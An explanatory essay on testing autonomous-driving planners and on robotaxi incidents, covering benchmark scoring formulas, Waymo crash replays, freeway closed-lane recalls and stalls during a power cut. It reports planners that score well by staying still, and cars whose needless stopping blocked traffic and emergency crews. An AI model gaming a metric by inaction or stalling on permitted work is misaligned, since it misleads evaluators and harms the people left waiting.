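In an open-loop test, a driving model proposes a path for each recorded scene, and researchers compare the path with what the human driver did or check it against the recorded traffic. The next scene is the same whatever the model proposes. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the model's path, so each movement affects the situations it faces next.

Errors can build up in closed loop. If a model steers 10 centimetres too far left every half-second, an open-loop test moves the car back to the human's position each time and records an error of 10 centimetres. In closed loop, the car is a metre off course after five seconds and may face the road at an angle that never occurred in training.

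Open-loop tests can also miss over-caution. A car waiting at a red light is stationary in nearly every frame, so a model can score well by learning that a stationary car stays stationary. In a closed-loop test, a car driven by that model never sets off. Xu, Lin and colleagues cite studies in which simply extrapolating the car's past motion, without camera images, did well on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset.

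Similarity to a human driver is a doubtful standard. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a recording in which measurement noise makes the human's car appear to hit the edge of the road. The benchmark measured how closely a simulated car matched the recording, so a policy that avoided the edge scored much lower than a less safe one.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, 2025) tested 83 planners in a simulator to measure how well open-loop scores predict closed-loop scores. Average distance from the human driver's path had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. A score that checks a single planned path for collisions, progress and similar outcomes had a correlation of 0.83. Their own two-stage test reached 0.89 and ran the planner only about a sixth as often as closed-loop testing does. They don't claim that any of these scores predicts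 how a real vehicle will perform.

### NAVSIM's hard scenes

Cao and colleagues' two-stage test is the basis of the second version of NAVSIM, the benchmark of recorded drives on which Ryu and colleagues tested their planner. Its hard split, *navhard*, contains 450 real scenes and 5,462 synthetic ones. The test works as follows:

1. The planner receives camera images from a real scene and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along it, and the other vehicles react by simple rules.
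2. The planner then receives synthetic images of the same place four seconds later, from positions up to 2 metres to either side of the human's and some distance ahead or behind. It proposes a new path from each position.
3. The positions closest to the end of the first path count most towards the second-stage score. The program multiplies this score by the score for the first stage.

In this test, the car's position is novel but the hazards are of familiar kinds. In one check, a planner scored 62.3 on the real first-stage images and 61.0 on synthetic copies of them, but 44.2 from the displaced positions, so the difficulty comes mainly from the displacement rather than flaws in the synthetic images.

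The score for each stage is

score = N · D · W · L · (5P + 5T + 2K + 2C₁ + 2C₂) / 16

N is 1 if the car causes no collision, D if it stays on the drivable area, W if it drives in the right direction, and L if it obeys traffic lights. Each falls to 0 for a serious violation. P measures progress, T is 1 if the time to collision stays long enough, K measures lane keeping, and C₁ and C₂ measure comfort. The program ignores any violation that the human driver also committed, since the human may have had a good reason for it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this could hide real failures.

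A car that stays still but loses no other points has P = 0 and scores 11/16 (0.69), while a car that causes a serious collision scores 0. The collision therefore lowers the score 3.2 times as much as making no progress does. In the first version of the score, whose formula is given in *SimWAM* (2026), progress accounts for 5/12 of the total, so a collision lowers the score only 2.4 times as much.

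These were some of the results on the navhard leaderboard in March 2026. The second and third columns cover the displaced positions.

| | Overall score | No collision caused | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 25.1 | 77.7 | 85.1 |
| RAP | 39.6 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| ZTRS | 48.1 | 91.1 | 63.5 |
| SimScale | 53.2 | 94.5 | 75.8 |
| DrivoR | 54.5 | 92.3 | 75.7 |

The three best of these planners caused fewer collisions but also made less progress, so some of their advantage may come from driving more slowly. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that receives the true positions of everything around it, had the highest score on the leaderboard at 56.6, so even perfect perception did not solve these scenes.

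DrivoR's result needs a caveat because the scenes used to validate the planner overlap with the test scenes. *Driving on Registers* (2026), which introduces DrivoR, discloses this overlap, which the benchmark's organisers had approved.

### Unfamiliar drivers

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduces BehaviorBench, which creates novel traffic on familiar roads by changing how the other drivers behave. It takes 1,000 highly interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings and fills them in turn with different kinds of simulated drivers, including aggressive and cautious ones. Another 1,000 scenes, chosen at random, represent ordinary traffic.

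A run scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, so a car that gets stuck scores the same as one that crashes. Any other run scores up to 1 for comfort, following the lane and staying near its centre.

The table shows average scores out of 100 on the interactive scenes. The self-play policy learned to drive by reinforcement learning in traffic made up entirely of copies of itself. The rule-based planner follows its lane and chooses the best of 15 candidate paths with different speeds. The hybrid uses the rule-based planner when that planner finds an acceptable path and the self-play policy when it doesn't.

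| Other drivers | Rule-based planner | Self-play policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 29.1 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Simple rule-followers | 24.0 | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| Cautious | 16.5 | 44.3 | 47.6 |
| Aggressive | 34.0 | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| Recorded human paths | 20.6 | 38.8 | 41.7 |

The self-play policy almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of itself. It caused at least ten times as many collisions among drivers that follow simple rules, and that number did not fall steadily over 100 billion steps of training. The policy did worst in recorded traffic, partly because recorded cars can't react.

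The rule-based planner can't change lanes and often waits for a gap that never appears. It did worst among cautious drivers, who also wait. Among simple rule-followers, it scored 24.0 on the scenes that required more negotiation and 63.7 on the random scenes, which required less. A conservative planner can therefore look good on a benchmark made up mostly of routine driving.

Distelzweig and colleagues also had one network drive in aggressive, normal and cautious styles. In the cautious style, it reached its goal least often, as expected, but it also crashed slightly more often than in the normal style. They think hesitation in dense traffic led to some of the collisions. The evidence is only suggestive because the difference was small, they show it only in a chart, and the surrounding cars all followed simple rules. If the result holds more generally, slowing down past a certain point does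 not improve safety.

### Rare events on real roads

Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo built the WOD-E2E dataset from rare events such as debris on the road, cyclists losing control and flooded streets. They searched driving logs with rules and a vision-language model, and people then checked the results. In a trial on about 6.4 million miles of driving, the automatic search kept 0.1% and the human check reduced this to 0.03%. The dataset has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, about half of them for training.

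The clips show events that are rare in ordinary driving, but training on the first half exposes a model to the same types of events as in the test clips. Some cities appear only in the test clips.

For a critical moment in each clip, trained raters chose three possible paths and scored them. Each path started with 10 points. The raters deducted 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or for inefficient driving, such as hesitation. They could deduct more if several faults occurred together. Of the three driving benchmarks, only this one has people explicitly judge whether caution was necessary.

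The program then compares the model's path with the three rated ones, three and five seconds ahead. If the path is close enough to a rated one, it receives that path's score. Otherwise, the score shrinks with distance:

score = rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

Here d is the distance between the two paths divided by the permitted distance. At speeds above 11 metres per second, the car may be 4 metres ahead of or behind the rated path after three seconds, and 7.2 metres after five. Suppose the best path is rated 10 and the model brakes more, so it is 6 metres behind after three seconds and 9 after five. The scores are 3.2 and 5.6, which average 4.4. A model that was ahead by the same distances would also get 4.4, unless another rated path was closer.

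The scoring program raises any score below 4 to 4, so a path unlike any of the rated ones gets 4 whether it is harmless or fatal. Poutine, the best model in the results Xu, Lin and colleagues published in 2025, scored 7.99. Adding training on the rare clips to their own baseline raised its score only from 7.14 to 7.22. The test is open-loop, so it doesn't check whether a car that stops for debris can get going again.

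### How much a crash costs in each benchmark

The three scores imply very different views of how bad a crash is:

| | Source of novelty | Cost of a crash compared with needless caution |
|---|---|---|
| navhard | Displaced position | 3.2 times as much as making no progress |
| BehaviorBench | Unfamiliar drivers | The same as getting stuck |
| WOD-E2E | Rare events | 2 points per safety fault, 1 per needless braking |

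*DriveDPO* (2025) gives a similar definition of success on Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark that Shi and colleagues used. A run succeeds only if the car arrives within a time limit without breaking a traffic rule, so it fails if the car gets stuck or crashes.

All these ratios are below five, so policy A would beat policy B on all the benchmarks. On a real street, a collision that injures someone is surely worse than five stuck cars. The scores penalise over-caution, but they probably penalise crashes too little to be a good basis for choosing a car to put on the road. They are more useful for finding where a planner fails.

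None of the three contains a kind of road missing from the training data. CARNOVEL's roundabouts and hills came closer to that, but in a less realistic simulator.

### Robot arms in changed conditions

Researchers testing robot arms usually create novelty by changing objects or cameras, or by forcing the arm into unusual movements. Seo and colleagues counted unfinished runs separately in their block-pulling test, so the arithmetic used for policies A and B also applies here. The version of their filter that also reacted to ordinary randomness had two fewer failures per 100 runs than UNISafe, but 20 more unfinished runs. That version is better only if a failure is more than ten times as bad as an unfinished run, which may be true for a robot handling glass but is unlikely for one handling wooden blocks.

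Such comparisons need runs that would have succeeded without the filter, and the Jenga replays included no such runs. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues included successful runs in their towel and spatula tests. If they had tested only on failures, the detectors that flagged nearly every run would have looked excellent.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Waymo uses counterfactual simulations of real crashes to find out how its software would have behaved in a driver's place. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and could use 72 of them. The others lacked records, involved only vehicles unlike Waymo's, or happened on roads that Waymo had not mapped or that had speed limits above 45 miles per hour.

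1. An outside engineering firm, which didn't know who would use the results or why, reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and similar records.
2. The researchers replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, in a simulation of the same stretch of road.
3. They timed the car's approach so that it would meet the other road user at the point of collision if neither took evasive action.
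4. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

The *initiator* is the road user who makes the first unexpected move, such as running a red light, and the *responder* is the one who has to react to it.

| Role of Waymo's car | Simulations | Collision avoided | Collision less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

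In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the car from behind. In 20 of the 32 collisions it avoided as the responder, the car didn't need to brake or swerve hard, usually because it had started to slow down early.

The perfect result for initiators is limited evidence of skill in an emergency. Many of the human drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lane or turned across oncoming traffic, and software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane will avoid such crashes almost by design. The responder results are better evidence, but there are only 39 of them.

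Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), the company's public summary, reports that the car avoided or mitigated 100% of crashes, excluding those in which it was struck from behind. This figure includes four collisions that still happened but were less severe. In one of them, the risk of serious injury fell only from 48% to 37%.

### Assumptions about other drivers

The other road user in these simulations never reacts to Waymo's car. Scanlon and colleagues call this conservative, because real drivers often brake before a collision. That is reasonable for the two vehicles that were about to collide. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, an earlier Waymo paper (2020), discusses simulations of what the car would have done if its human supervisor had not taken over. It notes that if the simulated car overlaps with a recorded one, the two wouldn't necessarily have collided in reality, because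 the other driver might have behaved differently.

The assumption is less conservative for surrounding traffic, which the reconstructions mostly leave out. When Waymo's simulated car brakes hard to avoid a collision, there is usually no vehicle behind it that might fail to stop, so the simulations can't detect rear-end collisions, the most likely harm from over-caution. They also contain no ordinary driving, so a car that braked for every parked van would do just as well.

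Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge further limits to their study. They used only one reconstruction of each crash, although the evidence often allowed several, and some of the collisions were avoided by small margins. They simulated the sensors at their average level of performance. Tests based on human crashes also can't reveal mistakes that only an automated car would make.

The 2021 study is weak evidence about novel situations because the roads were mapped and every crash for which police had recorded the surface happened on a dry road. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a much larger set of simulated emergencies, but its conclusions also apply only to responders in normal operating conditions. Waymo's own staff ran the 2021 study with the company's software and simulator, so outsiders can't easily repeat it.

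The original drivers are also an easy standard to beat, since some of them may have been distracted or drunk. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses a model of a sober driver who always watches the danger. In 16 conflicts drawn from ten years of fatal crashes in the same city, Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions and the model driver prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model driver by 84%. The model is a demanding standard because no human is always this attentive. But its results also show that attention alone would have prevented most of these collisions, and a difference of two in 16 could easily be chance.

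### What a fair test would report

Since caution is meant to depend on familiarity, a fair test would include a description of what the training data contained and separate results for familiar and novel situations. Each set of results would show how many runs ended with the agent completing the task, crashing, getting stuck or asking for help, and how severe the crashes were. Readers could then decide for themselves how much worse a crash is than a delay.

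Even from these figures, we can't tell whether one method is better than another or merely set to be more careful. Researchers could make policy A brake at a lower level of uncertainty until it also got stuck in 29 runs out of 100. If it then crashed only once, B's method would have no advantage. A useful test would therefore vary each agent's caution setting and compare crash rates when the agents get stuck equally often. It would also include a car that simply drives more slowly everywhere, as Wintel and colleagues did, and, where possible, an attentive human driver.

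The test would have to be closed-loop, with traffic that reacts, including vehicles behind the car. It would also need many runs, because an agent that completes n independent runs without a crash could still have a true crash rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 450 runs, the number of real scenes in navhard, that limit is about 0.7%. Showing that a car crashes in fewer than one in 10,000 novel situations would require testing it in about 30,000 such situations without a crash.

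## Robotaxis in situations they did not expect

Robotaxis carry paying passengers without a driver, and they meet unexpected situations in ordinary service. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading fleet in the United States. Some of its cars have kept going when they should have held back, and others have caused harm by stopping where they did.

### A rolling roadblock

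On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers held back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris. They used a *traffic break*, or rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across the lanes so that nobody can pass. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, a driverless Waymo tried to pass the patrol cars until an officer steered into its path, then stayed behind with the other traffic. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video in which the car edges towards a gap and hesitates. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car also drove briefly onto the shoulder.

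Traffic breaks are routine in California, but they confuse newcomers. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first one puzzled him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol cars. A cautious robotaxi could do the same without working out what the officers wanted. Staying behind delays the robotaxi by a few minutes if the patrol cars are just slow vehicles, while passing them could kill someone if there are people on the road ahead. A planner that gives weight to the models that predict the worst outcomes would therefore stay behind, as long as some of those models include people on the road.

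### Closed freeway lanes

The day before, three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Similar incidents had led to a recall in June. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and because Waymo owns its cars, it can usually make the repair with a software update.

The spring incidents below come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) gives the autumn figures from a later filing.

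| Date in 2026 | Entries | What happened | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars entered closed lanes | Changed the software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
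| 9 November | 3 | Cars entered lanes closed off with cones | Suspended freeway rides on 11 November |

Waymo said that in the spring incidents its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause is still a failure of caution, because a car that moves away from merging traffic may enter a lane where people are working. Elliot Slade, a passenger whose Waymo entered a work zone in May, described cars merging from all sides beforehand. He saw construction signs, lights and police, "and it sped up", he told CBS News in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

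A careful driver would have slowed down before the cones and stayed in an open lane, or stopped if there was none. The June update improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, raised the priority of avoiding them, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a zone. The methods in earlier sections try to produce responses like slowing down on suspicion, but here engineers specified this response for one hazard they already knew about. It also can't help if the software detects no sign of a construction zone.

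The November incidents show that the repair was incomplete. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's cars from all freeways on 11 November. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents had followed an earlier restriction and corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

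Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets on the same day, though it continued testing with trained staff behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed a recall of 4,488 cars, apparently its whole driverless fleet, over closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on the permanent repair when it announced the recall. Keeping the cars off freeways removes the immediate danger, but people made that decision after the incidents, and it doesn't give the cars a better way to respond to a closed lane.

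None of the 11 autumn entries led to a collision or injury, but this is weak evidence that such entries are safe. Even if the 11 were independent, the chance of a collision per entry could be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. They were probably not independent, since several cars entered the same closures.

### A stop signal that the car could no longer see

Waymo filed a second recall of its whole fleet on 19 November. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), it followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the filing, describes how the car recognised an officer's signal to stop and did so, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off without a signal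 to go and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction.

The cautious response was to wait until the officer released the car. Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain an officer's instruction while something blocked the car's view of the officer. The company finished updating its fleet on 6 November.

Unlike unfamiliar snow, a clear junction is a familiar sight, so a novelty detector that examined only the latest image might not have raised an alarm in this case. The missing information was an earlier instruction from someone no longer in view. If the car's state doesn't include that instruction, every model in an ensemble may predict that it is safe to go.

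NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. The report also mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles. These features may have contributed to the early departures. If so, a measure against one kind of over-caution made the cars less careful around school buses. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's update had fixed the problem, because most of the violations the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

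### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis stopped at the dark signals and in the middle of junctions, and the company suspended its service in the city.

The cars had encountered single dark signals before. Waymo later said that its software treats them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote workers to confirm that it was safe to proceed. With so many signals out at once, requests arrived faster than the workers could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

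Each car faced a junction it could usually handle. The unusual feature was the number of cars requesting help at the same time, which no single camera image would have shown. The cars would have done better to cross slowly, taking turns with other drivers, or at least to wait for an answer outside the junction. Waymo said it would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue for help, but people will also check fewer of the cars' decisions during a power cut.

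### Stationary cars and emergency crews

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation into hundreds of incidents involving Waymos. City leaders in Austin, Texas, told CNN that the cars had obstructed emergency crews, including those responding to a mass shooting in March 2026. Officials said that five cars were involved in that incident. San Francisco officials said that police officers often have to deal with stalled robotaxis.

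A stopped car can be safe for its passengers while blocking an ambulance. A cautious driver on a street full of sirens and pedestrians would turn off early, keep a lane clear, or leave as directed by an officer.

Since July 2026, California has let police cite the operators of driverless cars for traffic violations and let emergency officials close areas to the cars electronically. A closure can keep cars out of a street even if they don't recognise what is happening there, but officials have to send it in time, and California's rules don't apply in Austin.

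### When pulling over was the wrong fallback

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to about 7 miles per hour.

Pulling over after a minor collision is normally a sensible fallback because it keeps the car from blocking traffic, but here the cautious response was to stay still until someone had checked under the car. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over.

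The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon stopped driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after more types of crash. The update fixed a known mistake, but a car still needs to know enough about its surroundings to choose between stopping and pulling over.

### How remote assistance works

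When the software in a Waymo car reaches a situation it can't resolve, it sends a question to a remote assistance worker, along with camera views and a map of the scene. The worker might answer that a lane is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle, but does not normally steer the car. The car's software determines how to use the answer and continues to control the steering and brakes. A brief loss of connection therefore doesn't leave the car without a driver, but the car still depends on its own software to detect when it needs help.

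In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one worker for every 43 cars. About half of the workers were in the United States and half in the Philippines. In 2023, Cruise had about one worker for every 15 to 20 cars, and its chief executive said that workers were assisting each car 2% to 4% of the time.

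One worker for 43 cars may be enough on an ordinary day but not when the same event affects a whole city. Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark junction after every two minutes of driving and ask for help each time. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 workers can handle 140 requests per minute. Each car then gets an answer every 5.7 minutes on average, so it drives for two minutes and stands still for 3.7. To reduce the wait to the 30 seconds an answer takes, Waymo would need at least 160 workers for this one city.

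Hiring enough people to answer the cars' requests during the worst hour of the year would leave most of the staff idle the rest of the time. A company can instead let the cars resolve more requests themselves, or take cars off the road before the queue grows. Waymo took cars off the road during the power cut, and afterward it gave its cars more information so that they could resolve more requests themselves.

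### What the software registered

Public reports rarely show whether the software registered a situation as novel. A Waymo that enters a closed lane may have missed the cones, or detected them but treated the lane as open. It may have calculated a high uncertainty and driven on because another option scored worse, or requested help and received a wrong or late answer. These failures can look the same from outside the car, but each needs a different repair.

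The recall over flooded roads is a partial exception, because the software detected the hazard but responded wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo on a faster road "may slow but not stop" after it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. A better novelty detector would have made little difference in these cases. The June report on construction zones is less informative, because it attributes the 13 entries to a failure of recognition "and/or" a failure of priorities without specifying which applied to each.

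A robotaxi's behaviour does not reliably show what caused it. The hesitation at the rolling roadblock might have come from high uncertainty or from a patrol car moving into the gap. In March 2026, residents of Culver City, near Los Angeles, filmed Waymos repeatedly getting stuck while turning right at one junction. FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* could not establish whether the cause was the layout of the junction, the traffic or a software fault. To learn which kind of caution failed, investigators would need the car's records of what it detected, which actions it considered, how uncertain its predictions were, and when it asked for help.

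### Crash rates compared with human drivers

These incidents are a small part of Waymo's driving. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

Waymo divides the number of crashes involving its driverless cars by the miles they have driven. It compares the result with the rate for human drivers in the same cities, which it estimates from police reports and traffic data. It adjusts the human rate to reflect where its own cars drive, because a robotaxi that works in busy city centres faces different risks from an average car. It also adjusts the rate to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

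The 95% figure is less certain than the 82% figure because serious crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers would have had 60 serious crashes and Waymo's cars had 3, a reduction of 95%. A count of 3 could occur by chance if the true average were anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between 85% and 99%. Deaths are even rarer, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles for American drivers. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that robotaxis have not driven far enough to establish whether they have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers.

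Another objection is that Waymo's own staff choose the method and the human benchmark. Outsiders can check part of the work because companies must report crashes to the federal regulator. The *Los Angeles Times* analyzed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but its crash rate per million miles is falling. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, as it does in Waymo's crash reconstructions.

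The comparison also provides little evidence about freeways, since the version that Waymo's researchers published in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles, included only surface streets. WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, accepts that the data favour driverless cars but says that they often "can't understand context". Koopman called the incidents behind California's freeway ban "concerning" and welcomed the state's firmer response.

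A crash rate also leaves out most of the failures described here. The 11 times cars entered closed lanes in the autumn didn't count because no car hit anything, and the cars that stood at dark junctions or in front of emergency crews counted only if someone ran into them. Waymo's cars may well be much safer than human drivers on familiar roads, and the crash figures are good evidence of that. But nearly all the miles come from ordinary city driving, so the figures can't show how the cars would perform on their first snowy freeway.
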